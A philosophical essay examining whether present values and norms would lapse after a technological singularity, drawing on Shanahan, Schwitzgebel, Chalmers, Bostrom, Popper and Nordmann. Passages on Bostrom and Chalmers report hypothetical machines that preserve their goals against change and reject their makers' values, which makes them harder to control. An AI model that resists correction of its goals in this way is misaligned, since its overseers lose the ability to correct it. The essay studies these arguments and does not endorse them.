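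Shanahan makes the most sweeping claim. In the opening pages of his 2015 book, quoted in Carrigan's *Accelerating into the singularity* (2018), he wrote that the economy, the government, the law and the state "would not survive in their present form", and that the sanctity of life, the pursuit of happiness and the freedom to choose "would be superseded". Circumstances would force this to happen, without any need for philosophical reflection.

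Shanahan was explaining what a singularity would be, without predicting one. By his definition, an enormous change in technology that left existing values intact would not be a singularity. His claim about institutions is weaker than it sounds, since few institutions of 1800 survive in the form they had then. Carrigan, a sociologist, is inclined to see the idea of a singularity as a "techno-religion" shaped by late capitalism. That might explain why the idea attracts people, but it has no bearing on whether it is true.

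### Three ways a norm can lapse

A norm can lapse because people stop holding it. In 1800 a British gentleman who refused to fight a duel risked disgrace, but by 1900 he would have looked ridiculous if he had accepted. A norm may also stop applying because the circumstances it needs have gone. The medieval vassal's duty to fight for his lord lapsed because there are no longer any vassals, not because anyone refuted it. Or a norm may stop being justified. Londoners had good reason to black out their windows in 1940. By the summer of 1945 that reason had gone, although they still had windows and lamps, and a cautious household might have kept its curtains drawn.

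Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a government that brought back torture would have stopped holding a norm that still applied and was still justified.

The blackout also shows how a rule usually loses its justification. The facts changed while the aim of protecting people from bombs stayed the same. The end of the bombing was a reason to lift the blackout only because Londoners still cared whether they lived.

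Vinge's remark about isolated minds is mainly a claim that moral rules would stop applying, while Kurzweil's is mainly about what people would believe and care about. Shanahan's word "superseded" could mean either of these, or that values such as the sanctity of life would no longer be worth respecting. Readers are likely to take it in the last sense, which is the most dramatic.

### A person who can be copied

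In *New in Draft* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel assumes that some AI systems are conscious persons who deserve the same rights as people, and asks what happens if one of them, Shriya, duplicates herself. Shriya-1 keeps working as a scientist while Shriya-2 stays at home with a child. They begin with the same memories but soon become different people. Schwitzgebel points out that a system of individual rights needs "stable, countable individual persons", but AI persons like Shriya can divide and merge.

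The difficulty is easiest to see in voting. If ten million people vote in an election and the winner leads by 400,000, anyone who can make half a million copies of himself before registration closes can reverse the result. Schwitzgebel considers a waiting period of seven years, as for immigrants, but a patient candidate could start earlier. He also considers letting each AI person make only one copy a year, but if the copies have the same right, one person becomes 1,024 in ten years and more than a million in twenty. Making all the copies share a single vote would stop the abuse, but it would deny a full vote to a copy who has lived her own life for decades.

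When a person divides, it also becomes unclear who must keep her promises. If Shriya borrows $10,000 from a friend and then divides, the friend profits if both copies must repay in full. If only the original owes the money, she can give her savings to the copy and default. Courts could apply the existing rule for joint debts, which lets the lender recover the whole sum from either borrower, but only once. A promise of marriage is harder to settle, because Shriya's partner, Alaleh, now appears to have two partners.

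Suppose Shriya commits a robbery, copies herself the next day, and receives a ten-year prison sentence. Both copies remember the robbery. If the court jails both, the total punishment doubles. If it jails only one, criminals can keep a spare copy free. Schwitzgebel adds that AI persons might run at different speeds. A prisoner running at a tenth of human speed would experience the ten years as one year, and a prisoner running at ten times human speed would experience them as a hundred.

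The table applies the three kinds of lapse to these rules.

| Rule | People stop holding it | It stops applying | It stops being justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | Citizens come to accept votes in proportion to computing power | One voter can create a million others, so counting persons no longer gives each an equal say | Nobody deserves an equal say in government |
| Keep your promises | People stop expecting anyone to keep their word | The person who promised has divided, and the rule does not settle who owes what | Someone who relied on a promise has no complaint if it is broken |
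| Punish only the guilty | Courts punish every copy, and the public approves | Two persons remember the crime, and the rule does not settle which of them committed it | Punishing someone who did nothing is fair |

Copying gives good reason to think that these rules, as they stand, would stop working, but no reason to accept anything in the last column. A million copies at the polls would let one person decide an election, which is alarming only to someone who still thinks voters should have an equal say. The robbery is a puzzle because we think it wrong both to punish the innocent and to let the guilty escape.

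The law also has more experience with persons that can divide than Vinge's remark implies. Companies often split and merge, and courts decide which successor owes the old company's debts. Because one owner can found any number of companies, there is good reason not to let companies vote in national elections. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Simon Chesterman (2026) notes that legal systems have long extended legal personality beyond human beings, either because it was convenient or because the new person was thought to deserve it. He thinks neither reason is yet strong enough to justify extending it to AI.

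Joanna Bryson (2026) argues in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that artefacts should never be legal persons. She says that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. She also holds that no artefact can be the peer of a human being. If she is wrong about that, her policy would protect elections by denying rights to persons who deserve them. Schwitzgebel suggests designing AI persons to reproduce as slowly and expensively as people do, so that they fit existing institutions. He concedes that the AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive.

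Both proposals try to keep present norms working by controlling the conditions those norms depend on. To that extent, whether a norm stops applying is a political choice, and a trend in the cost of copying cannot determine it.

Some methods of judging outcomes would fail along with the rules. A workshop summary from CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, observes that standard economic and legal procedures struggle to evaluate replacing human beings with artificial intelligences or enhanced animals. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, adds up gains and losses for a given population, so it has no obvious way to compare futures that contain different people. The need for a better method does not imply that there would be nothing to compare.

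### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume noticed in 1740 that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, begin to say how things ought to be. An "ought", he thought, expresses something new, and the writer owes the reader a reason for it. The boldest claim about values after the singularity has this gap:

1. After the singularity, the most intelligent beings will not value freedom of choice.
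2. Therefore, after the singularity, freedom of choice will not be worth protecting.

The conclusion that existing values and norms would lapse follows only with an extra premise, such as "only what the most intelligent beings value is worth protecting". This is a very doubtful moral claim, and no growth curve could support it.

Trends can support the more modest claims. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to about 70 per cent in the early 2020s. A forecaster midway through that period could have predicted later opinion fairly well by extending the line. But the percentage does not show who is right, since neither the supporters of 1996 nor today's opponents are mistaken merely because they are outnumbered. Falling costs can likewise support a forecast that persons will one day be easy to copy and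 that some rules will therefore stop applying.

A proponent can reply that many norms exist to solve a problem and become pointless once it is gone. Hume himself took this view of property. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that if nature supplied everyone with everything they wanted, rules about ownership would be useless and nobody would have thought of them. If machines made most goods nearly free, much of property law might therefore lose its justification. This is a good reply, but it assumes that rules should serve people's needs, which is itself a present value, and the argument relies on that value still holding after the change.

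Another reply is that values are nothing more than what someone values. On this view, if everyone stopped caring about freedom, no fact would show that they were mistaken. Many philosophers hold some version of this theory, but they defend it with arguments about the nature of morality, and a singularity would not make those arguments stronger or weaker. The theory also allows people to judge the future by their present values, just as people today condemn the Roman arena although the crowds enjoyed it.

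The claim that all present values would lose their justification is also hard to defend because an argument for it needs a moral premise. If people can accept that premise today and it still holds after the singularity, at least one present value survives. A proponent could reply that no value is ever justified, but then the singularity would not change whether present values are justified.

### Would greater intelligence bring better values?

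A superintelligence that understood morality better than we do might supply the missing premise. Chalmers describes two views, which he names after Immanuel Kant and Hume. On the Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If intelligence brings rationality, an intelligence explosion would then bring a "morality explosion". Later machines might reject the values their makers gave them, which would make them harder to control but possibly better. On the Humean view, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was.

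The Kantian view gives less support than it seems to for the claim that existing values would lapse. If a superintelligence proved that some human value was irrational, that value would have been irrational in 2026 as well. The singularity would have exposed an existing mistake, as when people came to see that slavery was wrong, rather than made the value expire. Chalmers also points out that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and need not increase with intelligence. He leans towards Hume but says he cannot be certain.

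Bostrom developed the Humean view in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. More intelligence would make the machine better at making paperclips without giving it a reason to change its goal.

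Bostrom also argued that such a machine would try to keep its goal. If it expected to make a billion paperclips by staying as it is, but only a hundred by rewriting itself to enjoy music, it would judge the choice by its current goal and reject the change. He allowed that a machine might sometimes change its goals, for example to win the trust of others, or because it already had a preference about what its goals should be.

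A machine that wants to preserve its goals may still fail to do so. As Chalmers notes, a machine facing a crisis might have to build a powerful successor at once, with no time to get its values right, and redesign can have unforeseen effects. Even if each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its values intact, the chance that they survived unchanged would fall to about one-half after 69 generations.

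On Bostrom's view, human values would outlast the singularity only if someone managed to build them into the superintelligence. Indifference would be enough to end them, as in Chalmers's example of a machine that values scientific progress but does not care whether humans exist. In that case we could not expect humans to survive in the long run, and no one would be left to hold our values. Chalmers thinks the prospects are better if superintelligence comes from enhanced or emulated human brains, which would probably keep the basic values of the original people.

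GBH's *the ethics of the singularity* (2015) objects to giving machines our values. It argues that either machines cannot have values, and people are only trying to make a safe appliance, or they can, and are therefore persons with interests of their own. But Chalmers uses "values" for any goals or preferences, and a paperclip machine could have those without being a person. Even if the machines were persons, giving them values would not obviously wrong them, because parents do the same for their children. The essay's second alternative also assumes that persons deserve respect whatever they are made of, so it extends an existing norm to machines.

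A more serious difficulty is that norms may not hold between unequals. Hanson has argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share our values. Chalmers replies that beings much more powerful than us would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that their own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Hume discussed a similar case in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist or to make us feel their resentment, which is the position humans would be in after a singularity. He thought we ought to treat such creatures gently out of humanity, but that strictly speaking we would owe them no justice, because justice is an arrangement among rough equals.

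Good had proposed a rule for this situation, which Vinge reports from memory: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge found the idea wonderful, but most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior party would gain. The claim that norms would stop applying is strongest here, since it requires only a large and lasting difference in power, not minds that merge or divide. But on Hume's own account a duty of kindness would remain. Many later philosophers have also denied that justice depends on equal strength, and most people think that infants have rights despite their weakness.

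### Minds without a self

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity* (satori is the Zen Buddhist term for awakening), gave a fuller account of how a superior mind's concerns might differ from ours. He thought popular pictures of benevolent and psychopathic machines both rely on the values of modern Western society. His own proposal starts from the human mind's ingrained habit of treating the self as separate from the world, which he regards as a limitation.

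Shanahan described a series of stages of mind. Infants and many animals cannot distinguish how things seem from how they are. Most adults can, so they can investigate the world and discover their own mistakes. Some go on to wonder, as Descartes did, whether everything they perceive might be an illusion, and conclude that they can be sure only of their own thinking self. He thought this leads to questions about the self that no evidence can answer. A mind at the final, "post-reflective" stage would no longer feel the need to ask them.

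Shanahan thought that hardly any people reach this stage, because evolution has built concern for the individual organism into human brains. A machine would not have that history. He borrowed the philosopher John Campbell's idea of intelligent creatures that often divide like amoebas and fuse like particles, and added quiet periods long enough for them to complete a train of thought. Such a creature would conclude only that there is thought, not "I think", as Descartes did. It would have no bounded self, and questions about its own survival would lose their significance.

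This would undermine much of ordinary morality. Fear of death, saving for old age and the wish for privacy all assume a self that lasts. Shanahan suggested that a post-reflective machine might have no wish to reproduce or improve itself, in which case the intelligence explosion would stop. In Chalmers's terms, this would be a motivational defeater.

But one value survives in Shanahan's own account, since he held that a conscious being will act to relieve its suffering and that a reflective one can hope to be free of it altogether. Buddhists have taught for more than two thousand years that there is no lasting self, yet they have detailed rules against killing, stealing and lying. The philosopher Derek Parfit reported that when he stopped believing in a deep, separate self, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. Giving up belief in such a self can therefore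 widen moral concern. A proponent could correctly answer that Parfit and the Buddhists still had separate bodies and lived among people who believed in selves, while Shanahan's creatures would have neither constraint. What such creatures would care about therefore remains an open question.

Shanahan also challenged Bostrom's example of the paperclip machine. He thought sophisticated, open-ended thinking might be possible only for minds organised in certain ways, and that such minds could develop only along the path he described. If so, some goals would be incompatible with some levels of intelligence. But he offered this as a plausible conjecture and admitted that machines stuck at an earlier stage could still be powerful and destructive.

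### How people have revised norms before

Even the largest changes in morality have usually come about when people used some of their norms to criticise other norms. In 1848 the campaigners for women's rights at Seneca Falls, New York, rewrote the Declaration of Independence to say that "all men and women are created equal". Four years later Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, used the same document to criticise the country that celebrated it. Both appealed to a principle that their opponents already claimed to accept. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared the growth of knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, replacing some planks while standing on others, and the comparison fits morality just as well.

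So far, the discussion of AI has also applied familiar principles to an unfamiliar kind of being. According to tech-human's review of *The Technological Singularity*, Shanahan asks in the book whether a humanlike AI that could suffer should have rights, and whether one that could make moral judgements should be held responsible for its actions. Those questions rely on the principles that suffering matters and that responsibility requires understanding. He also discusses building moral constraints into a machine by making any violation count overwhelmingly against an action, though he warns that this is surprisingly difficult.

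Proponents answer first that revision takes time. Seventy-two years passed between Seneca Falls and the constitutional amendment that gave American women the vote, whereas Vinge thought that the human rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye". They also answer that repeated revisions can eventually replace most of the original norms. If each round of revision keeps nine-tenths of the existing norms, less than a tenth of the original ones remain after 22 rounds.

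Together, the two answers show that our descendants, or our machines, might end up with values we would not recognise, and that a sudden change could leave no time for argument. But if there were a good reason for each revision, the justification for the final values would derive from ours. If the change came too fast for reasons, nobody would have shown that the old values were wrong. Shanahan's phrase "force of circumstances" describes how people might come to abandon a value, but it leaves open whether they should.

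### Technology and moral change

Philosophers who study how technology alters morality call the process techno-moral change. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), identified six ways it happens. A technology can add options, change the drawbacks of a decision, make new relationships possible, change what people in a relationship expect of one another, shift the balance of power, or change how people see a situation. The contraceptive pill did several of these at once. It made sex without pregnancy a reliable option, gave women more control over the decision, and weakened one of the main practical arguments against sex before marriage.

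The mechanical ventilator is a more precise example. Doctors had long declared people dead when their heart and breathing stopped. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep the heart beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, so the old test no longer gave a clear answer. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed a new test based on the brain, and many countries later adopted some version of it. The technology had removed a condition that the rule depended on, and people replaced the rule. The prohibition on killing patients remained, and was a large part of why they needed a new definition of death.

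This matches a pattern that Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding described in 2010. They distinguished abstract principles, which change very slowly, from the rules of particular institutions and from local practices, which new technology affects much sooner. In *Pistols, Pills, Pork and Ploughs* (2022), Jeroen Hopster and colleagues argued that scholars of moral revolutions had paid too little attention to technology. Work in this field supports the proponents' general idea that machines can change morals, but the changes it documents are partial, and researchers can usually identify which technology affected which norm and how.

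The proponents' best reply is that pills, ploughs and ventilators changed people's circumstances but left the people much the same, whereas a singularity would change or replace the minds that hold the values. This difference is real, and it makes the partial changes of the past weak evidence that future change would also be partial. But if the past is a poor guide to how values will change, proponents cannot use the historical record to support their claim either. They have to rely on arguments about particular technologies, such as copying a person.

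### Value lock-in

Advanced AI might also do the opposite and fix some present values in place for a very long time. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this value lock-in and discusses it at length in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Until now, attempts to make values permanent have failed because rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and copies of a doctrine pick up errors. The First Emperor of China expected his dynasty to last for ten thousand generations and had rival books burned, but he died in 210 BC and the dynasty fell within four years.

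Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that human-level AI could remove these obstacles. A digital mind does not age. Its makers could store many exact copies of its goals, compare them regularly and correct any that had changed. They could also consult the original mind when unsure how to apply a rule. The three thought that an institution run this way could keep pursuing the same values for at least millions of years if it also had no serious rivals. Bostrom's argument that intelligent agents protect their goals supports the same conclusion.

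In this scenario, the singularity would preserve present values and end moral change, which could make existing moral errors permanent. For example, if someone had locked in the dominant values of 1700, slavery might never have been abolished.

A proponent can reply that a lock-in would preserve only the values of whoever controlled the system, and that everyone else's would disappear from public life even more completely. Freedom of choice, which is on Shanahan's list of basic values, could hardly survive a regime that had made dissent impossible. The proponent can also point to Chalmers's doubts about whether values would survive repeated redesign. Lock-in therefore does not show that most people's values would last, but it does count against the idea that faster technology must eliminate old values. The same machines could preserve a moral code or destroy it, depending on who built them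 and what the builders wanted, which cannot be inferred from a growth curve.

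## Objections to the singularity as a forecast of history

Some critics reject the argument for a singularity whichever curve best fits the data. They may think nobody can forecast the course of history scientifically, or worry about how such forecasts affect the people who believe them. Others suspect the singularity is a religious hope expressed in technical language.

### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper used "historicism" for the belief that history follows laws of development, so that anyone who discovers them can predict where it is heading. He dedicated *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) to the victims of fascist and communist belief in such laws. *Historical Laws*, an early review, objected that he had defined historicism selectively enough to link it with totalitarianism, but his main distinction does not depend on politics.

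Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, so people can test it in new cases, whereas a trend occurs in a particular place and period and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He wrote that a trend such as population growth might persist for thousands of years and then change within a decade. Three years later, von Foerster and colleagues published their doomsday equation, and population growth began to slow in that same decade.

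Human history also happens only once. Popper, quoted on the website Farnam Street, remarks that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will become a butterfly. A tobacco hornworm, the caterpillar of a large American moth, grows from about 1 milligram to 10 grams in some three weeks. An observer who had never seen another caterpillar and extended this curve for three more weeks would expect the animal to weigh 100 kilograms. The same observer would have had no reason to expect a moth, so the comparison also counts against certainty that no break will come.

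Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a clear case of what Popper opposed. Kurzweil traces it from the first chemical structures to a future in which intelligence fills the universe, and Fisher and Severini quote him calling the singularity our "destiny". We can observe only one universe, so nobody can test a law of its whole development on a second case. Perone's blog post *The same old historicism, now on AI* applies Popper's criticism to Kurzweil. Perone considers the predictions relevant and worth discussing, and objects only to presenting them as science.

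Kurzweil could answer that his law is about technologies, of which there are many. Engineers have cost records for dozens of products, from aircraft to solar panels, and can check whether a rule that fits some of them also fits the rest. Popper allowed that someone who finds the conditions that produce a trend can predict that it will continue while those conditions last. For example, progress in computing will accelerate as long as better computers speed up research more than the remaining problems slow it down. This claim is testable, but it is no longer a law of history, and it does not establish that the condition will hold.

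Critics of Kurzweil can make the same mistake. According to Fisher and Severini, the systems theorist Graeme Snooks accuses Kurzweil of unscientific historicism and then offers a different model of human and cosmic development.

### Predicting future knowledge

Popper later added an argument that he thought refuted historicism outright. Mises Wire, an economics website, sets it out in three steps:

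1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore, we cannot predict the future course of history.

The second step rests on the point that predicting a discovery in full means making it now. Popper thought this applied to machines as well as people, because a calculating machine cannot predict its results before it has worked them out. A superintelligence would therefore face the same limit.

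People can sometimes predict when a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. In 1990 the planners of the Human Genome Project expected to sequence human DNA within fifteen years, and the project announced its completion in 2003. They could not have written down any of the missing sequence, but they already had a method for reading it. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Physicists knew that fusion was possible, because it powers the Sun, but they didn't know how to build a working fusion power station, and no one has built one yet.

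Forecasts of human-level AI fall somewhere between these cases. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but researchers disagree about whether present methods can produce it in a machine. Fisher and Severini note that in 1983 Vinge said the technical process behind the singularity "cannot yet be predicted", but thought this was "not important". If Popper is right, it matters a great deal for the date, because nobody can say how long it will take to find a missing idea without knowing what it is.

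Popper accepted forecasts about society that say what will happen under stated conditions, and Chalmers's argument comes close to that form. It does not extend a historical trend, so Popper's distinction between laws and trends does not count against it. Popper's argument about knowledge does apply to Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI within centuries, but that forecast is loose enough to remain plausible even if we know little about how such AI would be developed.

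Mises Wire mentions a defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and never said they were inevitable. Proponents of the singularity could answer Popper in the same way, but a tendency that something else may interrupt does not justify expecting the singularity in 2045. A forecaster who wants to keep the date has to say how likely an interruption is.

### Is the course of technology fixed?

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, and weak ones consider it likely. The paper puts Kurzweil and Sam Altman in the strong group, citing Altman's description of the future as "unstoppable". Its example of the weak group is Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that the forecast depends on current technical trends continuing and on superintelligence being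 feasible. Sceptics differ in a similar way. Modis makes rival forecasts, while the philosopher Margaret Boden doubts that long-range forecasts are worth making.

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute turns on three questions that science cannot settle:

- Can a non-biological system be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
- Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
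- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back?

Fisher and Severini think transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must show that machine intelligence is feasible, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. Strong transformationalists must also be certain of all this, and Fisher and Severini regard that certainty as closer to faith in technology than to science.

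This is a good criticism of Kurzweil, whose argument depends on all three assumptions, but it is much weaker against Chalmers, whose argument depends only on the first. Evidence could also do more to settle the question about bottlenecks than Fisher and Severini suggest. Bloom and colleagues measured how much extra research it took to keep several technologies improving, and researchers could measure the same thing for AI.

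Fisher and Severini also question Bostrom's use of expert surveys, which he preferred to growth curves as evidence of when human-level AI would arrive. Only 31 per cent of the people invited replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. These respondents were probably more likely than most people to expect human-level AI, so the surveys may have made singularitarian beliefs look like neutral data. AI Impacts reduced this problem in 2023 by surveying 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2047. But only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and experts in building AI are not necessarily good forecasters.

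Fisher and Severini describe three possible futures instead of treating the singularity as inevitable. Bottlenecks could grow faster than innovations and lead to stagnation, the two could grow at the same pace, or innovations could grow faster and bring something like a singularity. Wars and economic crises might move the world from one path to another. Fisher and Severini want more historians and philosophers to join the debate, and partly blame universities for leaving it to the technology industry.

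Nordmann writes in *If and Then* (2007) that charts of accelerating progress have no standing among academic historians, who seem to ignore them as a crude reduction of a complicated history. Historians of technology mostly don't offer an alternative curve of progress. They and sociologists usually ask why a particular technology took the form it did. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, for example, studied the bicycle. In the 1880s young men liked the high front wheel for its speed and danger, while many women and older people found it unusable. The lower "safety" bicycle won over racing cyclists only when air-filled tyres turned out to make it faster.

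The historian Thomas Hughes explained why a technology may still seem to have its own direction. As an electricity network grows, for instance, it gains investors, trained workers and customers who have reasons to keep it growing. Hughes called this momentum, and it makes changing course difficult but not impossible. In the early 1970s American officials expected the United States to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but just over 100 were running that year. The shortfall was due to costs, slower growth in demand and public opposition rather than any change in the physics.

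A defender of inevitability can point out that inventors often reach the same result independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had never been born, people would almost certainly have had telephones soon anyway. This suggests that chance affects the details of history more than its broad direction. But the telephone was already within reach, so its history shows little about machines that nobody yet knows how to build.

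Competition provides a better argument. Vinge thought the advantages of superhuman intelligence were so great that people would do anything to get it first. Suppose ten developers could build it, and each has a 90 per cent chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is about 35 per cent. But their decisions may not be independent, since a treaty or a shared fear could lead them all to the same choice.

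Fisher and Severini add that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A self-fulfilling forecast can still be correct, but it depends on what people believe and choose, so it doesn't support the claim that technology will produce a singularity whatever anyone does.

### If and then

In *If and Then*, Nordmann criticized debates about human enhancement, including proposals to extend life indefinitely and connect minds to machines. He noticed that writers would begin with "if this became possible" and end by demanding immediate attention to the consequences, as though an improbable event had become inevitable. He called this "foreshortening the conditional".

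His clearest example is immortality. It is reasonable to say that if we could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some advocates go on to suggest that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. To support that conclusion, they would also have to show that the research is likely to succeed within some relevant period.

Nordmann argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource. People who debate machines that read thoughts may overlook deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors place electrodes in a patient's brain. The treatment already relieves severe tremors and depression when switched on, and it raises questions about dependence and control. He contrasts the debate over enhancement with the one over global warming, in which he says people first asked whether the trend was real and then what they could do about it, and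 nobody called for an ethics of life under water.

Some claims about the singularity rely on a foreshortened conditional, which treats a possible future as if it were settled. Debating the rights of uploaded minds in 2045 as if they were certain to exist by then would be an example. In a 2008 article, Nordmann accused the singularity's proponents of diverting public debate from the problems of existing technology, and he also disputed that innovation had accelerated.

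But Nordmann also applied the criticism to predictions of human-level AI, where it has held up less well. In 2006 Bostrom wrote that anyone who assumes there will be no human-level AI by 2050 is making a big assumption, and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating uncertain outcomes as equally likely. Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility, which is reasonable when the evidence is uncertain and the stakes are high. Human-level AI also looks much less remote now than it did in 2007, whereas no treatment has come close to making people immortal.

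The usual reply to Nordmann is that unlikely events deserve study if their consequences would be enormous. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. People insure their homes against fire for a similar reason, although very few homes burn down in any year.

Insurers, however, know how often houses burn down. If a probability is only a guess, someone can always claim our attention by imagining a worse disaster, however far-fetched. The reply therefore works only when there is some evidence that the event could happen. There is much better evidence that a machine could do research than that, say, a civilisation could turn whole galaxies into computers.

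In survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether speculation about the future reduces concern for the present. Reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against Nordmann's claim as it applies to public opinion. The experiments did not measure how parliaments divide their time or how foundations divide their money, and speculation may still draw both away from present problems.

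Michelfelder (2011) defends speculation in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, arguing that it can draw attention to neglected values and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. Nordmann would accept much of this. He thinks philosophers can learn from improbable scenarios so long as they don't believe them, and he welcomes public debate about immortality as a way for people to examine what they want. But he objects to treating the scenario as a forecast.

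### Responsibility before the break

Nordmann ended his 2008 article by calling the singularity story "an invitation to irresponsibility". He blamed a culture in which experts from different fields have to take one another's claims on trust, so that nobody holds the boldest forecasters to account. The same charge can apply to the claim that present norms will lapse, since people who expect today's rules to disappear soon may see less reason to obey or improve them.

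Even if existing values would lapse after a singularity, it doesn't follow that they have no force before it. A tenant whose building will be demolished next year still owes this month's rent. But expectations do affect behaviour, since people often keep agreements because they want others to keep them in future.

Suppose two companies have agreed to test their products for safety, and each earns 3 million a year while both comply. A company that cheats earns 5 million in the first year, but the agreement then collapses and it earns 1 million a year afterwards. Let d be the chance, each year, that the companies will still be doing business under the present rules a year later. The expected earnings, in millions, are

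complying: 3/(1 − d)

cheating: 5 + d/(1 − d)

Complying is at least as good for a company as cheating whenever d is one-half or more. A company that expects the present order to last about twenty more years would put d near 0.95, so it would do better to comply. It would do better to cheat only if it expected the present order to end within about two years. A forecast for 2045 should therefore do little damage of this kind, but an announcement that the break has already begun, like those of 2026, could do more if people took it literally.

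Calling a technology inevitable can also hide who is making the decisions. Nordmann complained that a newspaper article presented future technology as a force of nature rather than the result of investment and public choice. A company that describes the singularity this way draws attention away from its own decisions to build the machines.

This is a fair complaint about the strong transformationalists, but many proponents, including Vinge, write to influence what happens. Eden, who organised conference sessions on the singularity in 2009 and 2010, reports that none of the participants thought people should ignore the risks of AI. People who warn of these risks assume that present choices matter, and they would be pleased if their warnings proved false.

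### The comparison with religion

Critics have mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. Danaher, in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that such comparisons are common and seem to be meant as insults. Some scholars have made the comparison more carefully and reached different conclusions.

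Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe a movement they call Apocalyptic AI. It grew from the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Kurzweil popularised. Geraci had argued that its structure comes from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. The table lists the elements he identified alongside Chalmers's argument for superintelligence.

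| Element | In Apocalyptic AI | In Chalmers's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A divided universe | Mind against body, machine against biology | Not needed |
| Alienation | Frustration with slow learning and mortal bodies | Not needed |
| A glorious new world | Machine intelligence spreads through the universe | Superintelligence, which may be good or bad |
| Transformed human beings | People upload their minds into machines | A possibility, but not a premise |

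The parallel is close for Moravec and Kurzweil but very loose for Chalmers. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci also traces how these beliefs spread through magazines, technology companies and American government reports, and he notes that other approaches to robots and AI are common in Japan. Singler studied communities that are openly atheist and hostile to religion, and found that they had still returned to religious stories and images. Such work helps explain why people find the singularity appealing or frightening, but it does not address whether machines can design better machines.

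The philosopher Diane Proudfoot focuses on the hope that people will live for ever as software, which she calls technological supernaturalism. She suggests that fear of death draws people to this hope, as it draws them to religious belief in an afterlife. She also argues that a copy of a mind would not be the original person. Two copies of one person could not both be that person, because they would be different from each other, and a copy is still only a copy when there is just one. Parfit thought that having such a copy might be about as good as ordinary survival, so the dispute remains open. Proudfoot's argument about copies, if correct, would defeat only the promise of immortality, and she says that her psychological explanation does not show the singularity hypothesis to be false.

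The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues argue that belief in superintelligent machines is fideism, or belief based on faith, because neither pure reasoning nor observation adequately supports it. They don't conclude that the singularity will not happen. They compare it with Christian miracles, because both would be momentous events that the believer has not seen and that are distant in time.

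One objection is that Chalmers's first premise is not certain, because human minds might be able to do things that no ordinary computer can. AI running on such computers would then never reach the human level. This is logically possible, but there is little evidence for it, and Chalmers does not need certainty. If someone gives each of his three premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 per cent. A person who held the conclusion with that much confidence would be wrong if the estimates were wrong, but would not be relying on faith.

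Vinge replied that pure reasoning is of little use outside mathematics, and that experiments on the future are rarely possible. Planners therefore have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming about. He added that some faith among entrepreneurs does no harm, because without it the world would have fewer failures but also lose many good inventions. The charge of faith is accurate for those who consider the singularity certain or accept it without asking for evidence, but not for anyone who follows Vinge's advice and revises their view when the signs change.

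Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some scientists distrusted the idea partly because it resembled the biblical creation. In the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from the early universe, and most physicists came to accept that the universe had begun in a hot, dense state.

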